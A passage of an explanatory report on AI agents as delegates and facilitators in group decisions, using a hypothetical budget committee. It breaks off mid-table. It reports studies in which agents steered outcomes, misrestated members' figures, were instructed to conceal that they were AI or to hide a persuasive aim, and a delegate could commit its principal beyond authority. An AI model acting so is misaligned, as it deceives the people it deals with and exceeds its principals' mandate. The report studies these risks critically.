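A better test would be based on what the group decides. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as one whose presence leads, on average, to outcomes equivalent to those the real person's presence would have produced. Its measure compares the average payoffs from the group's decisions in the two cases and takes the largest gap across the decision procedures under consideration. Suppose the roof would get $30,000 in eight meetings out of ten with Tomas present and nothing in the other two, an average of $24,000. If his delegate wins the $30,000 in only five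 out of ten, the average is $15,000. The delegate falls short by $9,000, however closely each of its sentences resembles something Tomas might say. Jarrett and colleagues point out that small differences in what a representative contributes can compound as the interaction goes on, which a sentence-by-sentence score would miss. However, a delegate could also win the $30,000 by making promises that Tomas never authorised, and a measure based only on outcomes would not detect this.

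*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to live evidence here. Fifteen pairs of people met in virtual reality with a stand-in for an absent friend called Lee to plan a weekend. A researcher triggered the stand-in's prepared answers by hand. Fourteen pairs took Lee's preferences into account. One participant switched from pizza to beef noodles after seeing the stand-in point at the noodles.

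The researchers then asked 15 other people to watch the recordings as if they were Lee and had sent the stand-in. Several would have answered differently, but the conversation had already moved on, and their recorded comments could not change it. The pairs had treated the stand-in's answers as real input from Lee, which is the point of having a delegate. But this means a principal who disagrees with the delegate may find out only after the group has decided.

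### Speaking for people nobody has asked

A youth club's committee may include none of the teenagers who use the club. An agent could offer a teenager's view, but if no teenager has briefed it, it would have to make that view up.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this during a three-day student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 students had signed up because they cared about the subject, and no staff or local residents took part. In groups of four or five, they spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while an AI tool transcribed their discussion. A facilitator then had the tool generate personas for people whose views were missing, such as the owner of a small local business or a member of the university's facilities staff. The tool gave each persona a life story, an income and a political leaning. The students chose one,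 read its objections, and discussed whether to take them into account.

The students rated the tool highest for sparking discussion of missing perspectives. Some groups later proposed questions about the cost to small businesses that closely resembled the generated ones, but they left out most of the generated questions, which some students found too general. The students also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them than before the assembly. The tool may not have caused this change, because the students spent the rest of that day in other discussions and there was no comparison group.

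The danger is mistaking the generated view for evidence of what a real group thinks. One student explained that Tony, an invented business owner, cared about climate change but could not afford to act on it. This may be true of many business owners, but Fulay and Roy did not ask any. They warn that language models predict the opinions of minorities less accurately and can caricature them. The tool's instructions also required at least one person with little interest in sustainability, so a sceptic would have appeared regardless of how many lived in the neighbourhood. One student feared that such a tool could become a "poor substitute" for bringing in different people.

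If an agent presents the committee with an invented fifteen-year-old who complains that the youth club closes too early, Lena can telephone the club to ask about it. But if she tells the others that young people want later opening hours, she is presenting a model's guess as testimony. Tomas can correct his delegate when he gets back, but the invented teenager has no principal who could do the same.

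### What Tomas's delegate may commit him to

Hu and colleagues propose widening a delegate's authority in three phases. In the first, it shares only information that its principal has approved, and decides nothing. In the second, it may draw inferences and propose decisions, but the principal must approve them. In the third, it decides for itself. Their prototype belongs to the first phase. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes an even stricter arrangement, in which a spoken proxy for people who are in the room voices one point at a time, and only after its user has confirmed that point.

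Tomas can't approve every message while he is away, and doing so may not protect him very well. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use a delegate in a simulated group chat, after supplying some facts that they did not want the others to know. Having to approve every message did not make people reliable checkers, as only 62% correctly recognised when the delegate gave such facts away. The share was 68% when the software asked for approval only after detecting something sensitive, and 58% when it never asked. With about 150 people in each condition, the six-point difference between asking selectively and asking every time could easily be chance.

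It makes more sense to set the delegate's limits in advance and have it refer back to Tomas when the discussion reaches one of them. Several people in Bai and colleagues' studies wanted something similar. One hoped the delegate would promise a later reply when it was uncertain, and another wanted it to consult them before any really important decision.

| What happens in the meeting | What the delegate may do |
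|---|---|
| Omar asks about the state of the roof | Pass on the builder's warning in the words Tomas approved, including that it is second-hand |
| Lena asks which project Tomas would put first | State the preference in the briefing |
| Lena asks whether a $10,000 patch would do | Reply that Tomas has not covered this, and send him the question |
| Omar asks whether Tomas will collect quotes | Promise nothing, and pass on the request |
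| Ruth proposes $25,000 for the roof and calls a vote | Cast no vote, and send Tomas the proposal |

The last row is cautious because authorising the delegate to accept anything above a minimum would mean telling it the minimum. If it disclosed that Tomas would settle for $25,000, nobody would have much reason to offer more for the roof. Automatic checks would not remove this risk, because the detector that Zhang and colleagues used missed about one in six disclosures. Tomas therefore does better to keep both the figure and the decision to himself.

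Software could enforce the table at the step where CAPA commits to a claim. Before the agent words the claim, a program would compare it with the list of things Tomas has allowed. CAPA has no such check. Its judges check whether a contribution was timely, relevant and supported by the briefing, but not whether the principal agreed to be bound by it, and "Commit" is one of the verbs that can begin a point in the briefing.

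The committee also needs to know which of the delegate's words are Tomas's own. Bai and colleagues suggest marking the statements that the absent person has verified, so that others can tell them from those the agent generated. The instructions for CAPA's wording step conflict with this because they forbid any phrase that would reveal that the speaker is an AI. Khan and colleagues tested CAPA only on recordings, and write that live use would require explicit, repeated consent from everyone present.

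Ruth should not count the delegate's silence as Tomas's agreement. The delegate with the raw transcript stayed silent half the times the real person had something to contribute, so she can infer almost nothing about Tomas's opinion from its silence on a new proposal. She can instead make the division provisional and give him until noon the next day to respond. This favours Tomas, who gets to reflect overnight while the others had to decide on the spot. Ruth can limit the advantage by letting him vote or add information but not veto the result. If he hasn't replied by noon, the three votes from the meeting decide.

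## Using an agent as facilitator without letting it steer the decision

Now that Tomas is back, the committee doesn't need a delegate, and Ruth can return to her first idea of an agent that only manages the discussion. In her assignment, she forbids it to propose or favour any division of the $60,000. The agent can obey that and still change the division by what it repeats, whom it calls on and when it sums up.

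### A facilitator for real donations

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) by having 879 online participants, a few of whom took part twice, divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three met by text chat for three rounds, with three different charities in each round. In each round, members privately chose a percentage split, talked for five minutes, and then privately chose a final split. They did not have to agree, but groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more weight in the payout.

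The first experiment (204 people) compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group towards consensus on an exact split. In the second experiment (675 people), each group had one round without a facilitator and one round with each of two Gemini facilitators. The summariser recapped opinions and suggested next steps. The "principles" facilitator checked for six faults, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and stepped in briefly when it found one. Both had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

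Parisi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. During the discussion it rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the principles facilitator, but the differences were not statistically significant. A facilitator had little room to increase agreement, since at least half of the groups without one finished in perfect agreement.

When asked at the end which round they had preferred, participants significantly favored the facilitated rounds. Those who cared most about how the money was divided were the least likely to choose the round without a facilitator. But just after each round, average satisfaction had been 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator.

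### Where the money moved

One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received an average share of the budget that was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. On the committee's $60,000, 5.5 points would be $3,300. The sums in the experiment itself were small. The charity received $712, and the two shifts together cost it about $65 if we ignore the extra weight for agreement.

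Parisi and colleagues planned the size of their experiment around agreement and call the analysis of steering exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a shift. If the facilitators had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant at the usual 5% level about 60% of the time. But the reported shifts were significant at p < 0.001. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one of 18 comparisons reaching that level is less than 2%, so the number of comparisons alone does not explain the shifts.

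Other problems are harder to dismiss. Three people who have persuaded each other to choose the same split are closer to one observation than three, and the paper does not report whether the test accounted for this. If it did not, a p-value right at the 0.001 threshold could rise to about 0.06. Each group also discussed the charity only once, so the comparison is between different groups, about 75 per condition, and it uses their final splits without subtracting the ones they chose before talking. If the groups without a facilitator happened to favor the women's fund unusually strongly from the start, both facilitators would appear to have steered money away from it. The researchers have the opening splits, so they could check this.

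They also report that Gemini raised donations to an animal charity in the first experiment. But every round of that experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison must rely on groups outside it. The study gives Ruth good reason to take steering seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

### How a summary becomes a proposal

Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators turn unusual proposals into anchors by restating them. An anchor is a number that people adjust from instead of starting afresh.

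In one discussion, a group had to divide its budget between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had chosen 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Another had given everything to the animals but could "definitely change". The third preferred animals without naming figures. Gemini repeated both splits. When the first member remarked that 50% each would be fine too, Gemini called this a suggestion and asked the members one by one to confirm a 50/50/0 split. It stated that split in five successive messages, but the 40/40/20 split only once. The group was unanimous within three minutes of Gemini's opening message.

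The agent did also ask whether anyone wanted to leave something for the orphans. The members were pleased with the result, and they might have reached it anyway.

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) measured the effect of repetition without any AI. In the study, 177 students read comments from a focus group and estimated, from 1 to 7, how strongly the group favoured preserving open land. The average estimate was 4.7 after one comment, 5.4 after three comments by one person, and 6.2 after three comments by three people. One person's repetition therefore raised the estimate about half as much as two extra supporters did. The paper's summary figure of 90% is higher because it compares the ratings themselves rather than the increases, and by that measure a single comment scores 75%.

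In another of their experiments, some students saw the same email from one party member three times on a page, as if the software had duplicated it. They estimated support within the party at 44%, while students who saw the email once estimated 38%. The effect remained among those who knew that only one person had written. A facilitator's recap likewise repeats a member's opinion to the group without adding a supporter.

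Suppose the committee members have each written down a division, in thousands of dollars:

| | Playground | Youth club | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Omar | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Tomas | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Lena | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 17.5 | 25 | 17.5 |

The agent might sum up: "Lena would give the youth club $40,000, and the others lean towards about $20,000 for each project. Is there a midpoint?" The averages are accurate, but the midpoint gives the youth club $30,000 and the other projects $15,000 each. Lena's figures count for half of that result, instead of a quarter as in a plain average, so the youth club gains $5,000. The summary also hides the disagreement about the roof, because "about $20,000" covers both Omar's $10,000 and Tomas's $30,000. Nobody asks Tomas why he wants so much, and he doesn't mention the builder.

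The agent could write this without obviously breaking its instructions. In the charity study, the summariser's instructions forbade it to suggest amounts but also included an example sentence that proposed looking for a midpoint.

An agent can also restate members' numbers incorrectly. In another group, GPT-5 mini kept averaging the members' splits and asking them to accept the result. One member wrote "40-40-20" and added that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. GPT-5 mini counted 40 for the rainforest and 20 for aid to Sudan. This error moved nearly seven points of its proposal from Sudan to the rainforest, four seconds before the discussion ended.

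Anchoring is plausible, but the evidence that it caused the shifts is thin. If restating were the main cause, the summariser should have moved more money than the principles facilitator, but it moved less. Parisi and colleagues found larger shifts for charities on which people's splits varied more. That fits anchoring, but averages also vary more by chance when opinions are spread out. The principles facilitator's requests for reasons may have hurt a charity whose work is harder to describe. In a round without a facilitator, one member found the women's fund "too vague". Gemini may also be biased towards some causes. Parisi and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

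### Feeling included and taking part

Parisi and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of inclusion". In explaining their preference, 90 of those who preferred the summariser and 106 of those who preferred the principles facilitator mentioned inclusivity, for instance that everyone was heard. In the abstract, they call this the main reason, though more people praised the summariser's recaps (141) and the principles facilitator's questions (134).

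The transcripts show no such improvement. Inequality, measured as the variance in the number of messages the three members sent, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the principles facilitator. These differences are well within the margin of error. The members together sent about 14 messages per round with either facilitator, and 15 without one.

However, the gap between how included people felt and how included they were is narrower than the word "illusion" implies. After every round, participants rated how far they had felt heard, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one, so facilitators did not make people feel more included at the time. Participants who had liked a facilitator mentioned inclusion later, when they gave their reasons. Counting messages is also a crude measure, since a member who posts once can change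 everybody's mind.

Participants' preferences were an equally poor guide to how much room an agent left for the members. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words in five minutes, while the three people together wrote about 100. Participants preferred GPT-5 mini and the similarly wordy Gemini to Haiku, which wrote 226 words and left people slightly more space. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation, not by user satisfaction.

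An AI facilitator can broaden participation. In the city experiment, Alsobay and colleagues found that every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. The agent addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Some participants said this got quiet people talking, but others felt singled out.

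### A facilitator that improved decisions

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit. The study gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile task, choosing the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes. All members saw four of each candidate's ratings, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Candidate A had four "exceptional" ratings and candidates B and C had three each, but A was ahead on only one member's sheet, while B was ahead on another's and C on the third's. Participants knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the best, and they earned a bonus if all three voted for that person.

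Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), as did 26 of 46 when each member had a private one. The samples are small, so the true improvement could be slight or very large. The 95% interval for the odds of success is 1.15 to 6.28 times the odds without a facilitator.

The facilitator could intervene in three ways. It could give a summary listing the ratings that members had mentioned for each candidate, nudge a quiet or vague member for specifics, or play devil's advocate against an early consensus by making the case for another candidate.

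The software checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each possible intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. Several parallel topics raised the score for a summary, a member's silence raised the score for a nudge, and quick agreement raised the score for a devil's advocate message. An intervention's score fell if the facilitator had recently made one of the same type. The software went ahead with the highest-scoring intervention only if it scored above 70. The scoring guide put moderate need at 60 to 70 and strong need at 80 to 100, so in effect the need had to be strong. GPT-5 then wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and restarted the scoring.

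Suppose three members of Ruth's committee quickly settle on an equal split while Tomas says nothing. If the scores are 45 for a summary, 85 for a nudge and 78 for a devil's advocate message, the agent nudges Tomas. If they are 45, 68 and 62, the agent stays silent.

The facilitator did not know the ratings or the right candidate, and learned only what members wrote in the chat. But the instructions for the shared version listed which attributes each member knew about, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. Ruth can't give her agent a list like that, because she doesn't know that Tomas has talked to a builder. The facilitator's summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was how participants were supposed to choose, so the summaries showed which candidate was ahead.

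Part of the gain came from sharing more information. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of A's six private ratings, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, and the difference from 1.7 was too small to rule out chance. They still chose correctly as often as groups with the shared facilitator.

Greater agreement may explain some of the rest. Both versions made a unanimous vote much more likely, and a group with two votes for A and one for B counted as a failure. A facilitator that only persuaded the third member to join the other two would therefore have raised the success rate. In 19 of the groups, no member could see more exceptional ratings for A than for either rival by the end of the discussion. Six of the 11 such groups with a facilitator still voted unanimously for A, compared with one of the eight without.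 These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the facilitators also led people to agree for reasons other than the facts. That helped when there was a right answer to agree on, but in a budget meeting it could just as easily lead people to agree on Lena's $40,000.

### Why the results differ

The city experiment left as much room for improvement as the hiring experiment, but only 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without facilitation. That difference could easily be chance. Still, a rough 95% interval for the facilitator's effect runs from 23 points worse to 6 points better, which excludes a gain as large as the 24 points in the hiring experiment. The facilitator got about three more of the 30 facts into the discussion, but the facts discussed favoured the best city in hardly more of the groups (63% compared with 60%).

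| | Charities | Cities | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment by | Parisi and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
| Right answer | None | The city with the best balance of facts, by the researchers' count | The candidate with the most exceptional ratings, as participants knew |
| Members' information at the start | The same for everyone | Favoured the same wrong city on all five sheets | Favoured a different candidate on each sheet |
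| Facilitator's task | Help the group agree | Hear from everyone and keep score, every 90 seconds | Summarise, nudge or challenge when a score passed 70 |
| Result | No significant change in agreement, and up to 5.5 points less for one charity | More facts but no better choices | Correct unanimous votes up from 32.6% to 56.5% |

A new fact could show the group that it was wrong in the hiring task, but not in the charity task. The right charity split depends on how much one values women's rights, orphans or oceans, so a facilitator could change the split but could not make it more correct.

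Starting positions probably explain much of the difference in results between the hiring and city experiments. In the hiring groups, one member had reason to support A from the outset, and the others disagreed with each other. In the city groups, new facts had to overturn an opinion that all five members' information supported. The hiring groups also had an explicit rule for turning facts into a choice. But the experiments differed in group size, timing and model (GPT-4o for the cities, GPT-5 for hiring), so the effect of each difference can't be isolated.

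The facilitator's instructions also matter. In the first charity experiment, the instructions directed the facilitator towards consensus, whereas the hiring facilitator challenged consensus that came too soon. But challenging early agreement does not prevent steering. The principles facilitator detected agreement that was premature or lacked reasons more often than any other fault, and the largest reported shift occurred with that facilitator.

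The committee's decision is partly like hiring, because whether the roof will last the winter is a question of fact, and partly like giving to charity, because choosing between a better playground and a better youth club is largely a question of values. Ruth can therefore let the agent be fairly active while members share what they know, and restrict it once they start discussing amounts. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether a facilitator like theirs helps when there is no correct answer, so the restrictions are an untested precaution.

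### Facts first, then amounts

Ruth should not tell the agent which division she prefers, or give it access to emails in which she says so. The agent can probably still help the committee without this information, since the hiring facilitator was useful without knowing the answer. Withholding her preference isn't enough by itself to prevent steering, because the charity facilitators had no instructions to favour any charity either.

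The round of questions at minute 10, already in the assignment, brings out the facts, and members should write down their divisions only after it. Córdova and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, who found that knowing one another's preferences makes a group's decisions worse. A form can collect the four divisions privately and show them all at once, so that no figure carries extra weight because it came first.

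From then on, the agent should not repeat individual amounts, average them or look for a midpoint. If someone asks where things stand, it can repost the whole table with a name beside each row. It should name the person behind any later proposal and distinguish offers ("Lena proposes $40,000") from concessions ("Omar could live with $40,000"). Gemini blurred that difference in the discussion about the orphans.

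Names alone will not remove the effect of repetition, since it persisted among Weaver and colleagues' students who knew that only one person had written. Knowing where the group stood removed it only briefly. Princeton students who knew that their fellow students generally opposed professional schools were not misled by one person's repeated support for them if they answered at once, but they were misled after reading an unrelated article for five minutes. Ruth should therefore have the table reposted immediately before the vote, even if everyone saw it earlier.

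Minority positions need special protection in any written summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions from 3,000 people about public questions, and found that they systematically under-represented minority views. A committee of four is easier to summarise, but "the others lean towards about $20,000" still under-represents any member who disagrees. Asking a second general-purpose model to check the summary is a weak safeguard, because such models' ratings in that study correlated only weakly with people's own (never above 0.4).

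*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a human facilitator could edit the AI's drafts before the group sees them. Ruth has a vote and a preference, so it would be fairer for each member to approve the sentence about their own position. The same paper proposes using AI to help write dissenting notes. Tomas could attach one to the minutes if the others outvote him on the roof.

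The devil's advocate needs the most adaptation. In the hiring experiment it argued for a particular rival candidate, but in a budget meeting that would mean arguing for a particular division of the money, which Ruth has forbidden. The agent can instead go through the projects in agenda order and ask the people who gave the most and the least to each one to explain why. This rule treats the projects alike and leaves the agent little to choose. When the discussion gets to the roof, Tomas has to explain his $30,000, and the committee hears about the builder before it votes.

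## Deciding how many agents to admit and whether to disclose them

Until now Ruth's committee has had one agent at a time, and everyone has known it was an agent. That can change without anyone planning it. If Omar, Lena and Tomas each connect their own assistant to the call, the meeting will have four people and four agents, counting Ruth's. And if Omar lets an agent type under his name, the others will think he wrote its messages.

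### Twenty-four players and one shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested how the share of agents in a group affects how the group reaches agreement. Groups of 24 played a description game. Every player saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and described it in one English sentence. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random, showed them each other's sentences, and paid both according to how similar the sentences were in meaning. Players had no set vocabulary, so a shared description could emerge only from these pairings. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

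Agreement here means the average similarity between the players' sentences in the last round, where 1 would mean identical sentences.

| Agents among the 24 players | Agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 3 (one eighth) | 0.751 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (one third) | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (half) | 0.594 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (three quarters) | 0.725 | 4.3% higher |

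The group with three agents and the group with eighteen agreed about equally well, but they settled on different kinds of description. With three agents, the words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit". With eighteen, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", and hardly any description still compared the figure to something in the real world. People in the group with eighteen agents were also less likely to say they agreed with the final description.

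The recovery at three quarters is partly due to how the measure works. Only 15 of the 276 possible pairs in that group are between two people, so the 0.725 mostly reflects how similar the agents were to each other and to the people who had adopted their wording.

### Agents that start alike and change little

In the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, the agents' descriptions already resembled each other far more than the people's did, because all the agents ran on the same model. Over the first 20 rounds, the people adopted much more of their partners' wording than the agents did. A person in the group with eight agents met an agent in about 14 of the 40 rounds and read much the same sentence each time, while the human partners in between offered more varied ones. These agents had instructions only to earn as many points as possible, not to promote their own descriptions.

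Chen and colleagues attribute the dip at one third and one half to a stalemate, with enough agents to keep drawing people away from each other's wording but too few to bring everyone over to the agents' wording. With only three agents, a person met an agent in about five rounds, and the agents seem to have adapted to the people. That last comparison was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few agents.

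To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues ran three more groups in which one third of the members were agents, and changed how the agents behaved. They then calculated the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the wording. In the original group the ratio was 0.60, so the agents had shaped the wording more than the ideas.

- Stubborn agents, with instructions to keep their descriptions as constant as possible, lowered agreement by a further 9.6% and raised the ratio to 1.30.
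- Accommodating agents, with instructions to reuse their partners' phrasing, left agreement roughly where it was and lowered the ratio to 0.34.
- Agents running on a smaller model from the same family brought agreement back up to 0.725 and lowered the ratio to 0.46. Chen and colleagues think the smaller model could not keep to one description from round to round, so people settled on one among themselves.

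The main experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a smaller open model that is much less capable than those vendors now put into meetings. If agents influence groups because they are consistent, current agents may have more influence.

The 127 participants were enough for only one session per condition, so each percentage in the table compares only two groups. The 8.0% rise has the weakest support, since it comes from a single group with three agents. The dip at one third has better support, because the groups with stubborn and accommodating agents were made up of different people and also finished well below the all-human group.

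### From a tangram to a budget

The game is a reasonable model of how a group settles on its terms. Whether the committee talks about "three equal priorities" or "a roof that may not last the winter" is a convention of this kind, and it can affect how money is allocated. The game is a poor model of the decision itself, because no description of the tangram was better than another, no player held a fact that the others lacked, and players were paid for agreeing, so they lost money by holding out. Players also met in pairs and could not argue, whereas everyone on the committee hears every message and Tomas can explain why he disagrees.

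Ruth also cannot use the table to find a safe number of agents. One agent added to four members would make up a fifth of the group, a share Chen and colleagues did not test, and two would make up a third. In a meeting, the number of agents may matter less than how much they write. In the charity experiment, GPT-5 mini was one of four participants but wrote about 85% of the words.

The finding most likely to carry over is that copies of one model start alike, so their agreement is weak evidence. Suppose an agent is wrong 30% of the time about whether a roof repair can wait a year. If two agents make their mistakes independently, they are wrong about 16% of the time when they agree (0.09 out of 0.58). If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, they are still wrong 30% of the time, even though the committee hears two agents agree. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between.

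More than one agent can still be useful. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared advice from one, three and five AI advisers. People decided more accurately with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. This result may not apply to group deliberation, because advice is easier to set aside than a participant who keeps talking.

### An agent that changes its mind

A second agent can also influence people by giving in. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which one agent argued for healthier eating over five turns of text chat. Some participants faced it alone. Others had a companion, "Dialogue Agent Yuu", which the first agent also tried to persuade. Yuu began with doubts and either accepted the argument in the third turn or resisted it to the end. In some conditions, Yuu and the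 participant first chatted about their habits.

When Yuu had chatted with people beforehand, their attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale if it gave in than if it held out. Holding out had the clearer effect, reducing the change to 0.36 points below the level with no companion. When Yuu chatted and then gave in, people moved only about 0.27 points further than with no companion, which was not statistically significant. When it gave in without the earlier chat, they moved no further than with no companion. The 0.63-point gap is therefore not strong evidence that people follow a persuaded AI. People's acceptance did jump in the turn when Yuu gave in, but part of the jump was a recovery, because Yuu's doubts had been holding acceptance down until then.

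On Ruth's committee, one agent might suggest an equal split while another raises a doubt and then says it is convinced. Members would have seen an objection answered, even if nobody had mentioned the roof. An agent that never stops objecting could also do harm by putting people off a sound proposal. Labels would not necessarily prevent either problem, because participants could already tell from Yuu's name that it was an agent.

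### Teammates that nobody recognised

Chen and colleagues' players knew that agents might be present, but Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) gave their participants no such hint in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. The 905 participants worked in groups of three, using a ten-minute text chat to rank items for surviving in the snow, debate whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, or invent a film plot. In many groups, one or two of the three members were AI agents.

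The researchers designed these agents to pass for people. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, but never more than three times in a row. The researchers instructed the agents to use casual phrasing, make occasional small mistakes, and never reveal what they were. Supportive agents gave plenty of encouragement, while contrarian agents questioned any emerging consensus.

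Afterwards, participants identified an AI teammate as AI only 30.8% of the time, and they mistook a human teammate for AI 27.6% of the time. In a group of two people and one agent, each person judges one human and one AI teammate, so when they called a teammate AI, they were right about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The agents still affected their teams. A single contrarian agent lowered psychological safety, people's sense that they can speak up or take risks without being punished, by about two thirds of a standard deviation compared with all-human teams. Raters who did not know which groups contained agents also scored discussions with a contrarian agent 0.86 standard deviations lower in quality. A single supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and left psychological safety about the same.

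Yet on the survival task, which has an expert answer, people who had worked with one contrarian agent improved their own rankings more than people from all-human teams, even though their discussions felt worse to them and looked worse to outsiders. This fits the hiring experiment, where a facilitator that sometimes played devil's advocate led to more correct votes. However, a facilitator that objects occasionally is easier to tolerate than a teammate that objects throughout.

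Yan, Han and colleagues conclude that disclosure alone is not enough, but their experiment can't establish this because they didn't disclose any of the agents. The main effects remained when they allowed for how well people could tell agents from humans. However, guessing correctly after the discussion is different from knowing from the start.

### Clues that people did not use

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines why detection failed. Its data appear to come from the same experiment, with 786 of the same total of 905 participants, so it should not count as a second confirmation. People in this subset did no better than chance, and those who knew more about AI did not do significantly better than the rest.

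A statistical model that used only the wording and timing of the chats identified the agent in 95.3% of the groups it examined, compared with a third expected from guessing. The agents used fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and their tone was more positive. People relied on other signs and tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although across the whole sample the agents were, if anything, slower.

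Ruth should therefore not expect members to notice an undeclared agent. She can't rely on detection software either, because this model was trained on agents with one set of instructions and might miss others. Four people who know each other would notice an unfamiliar fifth name, but the danger is greater when an agent writes under a member's name or when the meeting is open to strangers online. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a real case, in which University of Zurich researchers ran covert AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum.

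### What a label changes

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much protection that disclosure offers by having 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

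| What people saw | Average shift towards the bot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label on its own made no difference because between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had been talking to an AI. Members of a meeting who mistake an agent for a human colleague would learn something new from a label, but no experiment described here compares labelled and unlabelled agents in that situation.

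In Chen and colleagues' game, players were less willing to adopt a description when they believed that an AI had written it, except in the group with eighteen agents. But they gave these ratings after the game and were often guessing, so some may have decided that a description came from an AI because they disliked it. If the reluctance is real, it may also lead members to discount true and important information about the roof because it came from the agent.

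Revealing the instructions halved the bot's influence, perhaps in large part because they were so unflattering. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Perhaps people ignore a warning that someone wants to persuade them, but react when they read that the bot was instructed to hide that aim. This is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in subject and wording.

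Showing the instructions has a more basic limit in Ruth's case. It reveals what she asked her agent to do, so it would help the other members if she had told it to steer money to the youth club. But an agent that has misread its assignment steers without any such instruction, and "Help the committee reach agreement" would look harmless on the screen. Members might still improve the instruction if Tomas reads it and asks whether it should mention hearing the facts first.

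### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

There is good evidence that hidden influence can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

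This large field experiment counts against the idea that an agent can easily persuade people without their noticing. But the conversations were one-to-one, so participants didn't see others being persuaded or have to reach a decision with them. In a committee, if an agent convinces Omar, the other members then hear the agent's argument from Omar as well.

The covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about its subject. The gap between 1 and 21 points therefore reflects how much persuasion took place as well as how open it was. A committee's agent never has to wait, because the committee spends the full 40 minutes discussing how to divide the money. The bot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested was told to conceal its aim and still moved people by about 13 points in one short chat on its topic. Its aim was only partly hidden, however,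 because people knew that a campaign for the policy had sent it.

Some of the larger effects fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September. This is reassuring for elections some months away, but less so for a committee that votes ten minutes after the discussion, because its members may return to their earlier opinions after the money has been spent.

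### What Ruth's committee should choose

| Choice | What it offers | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
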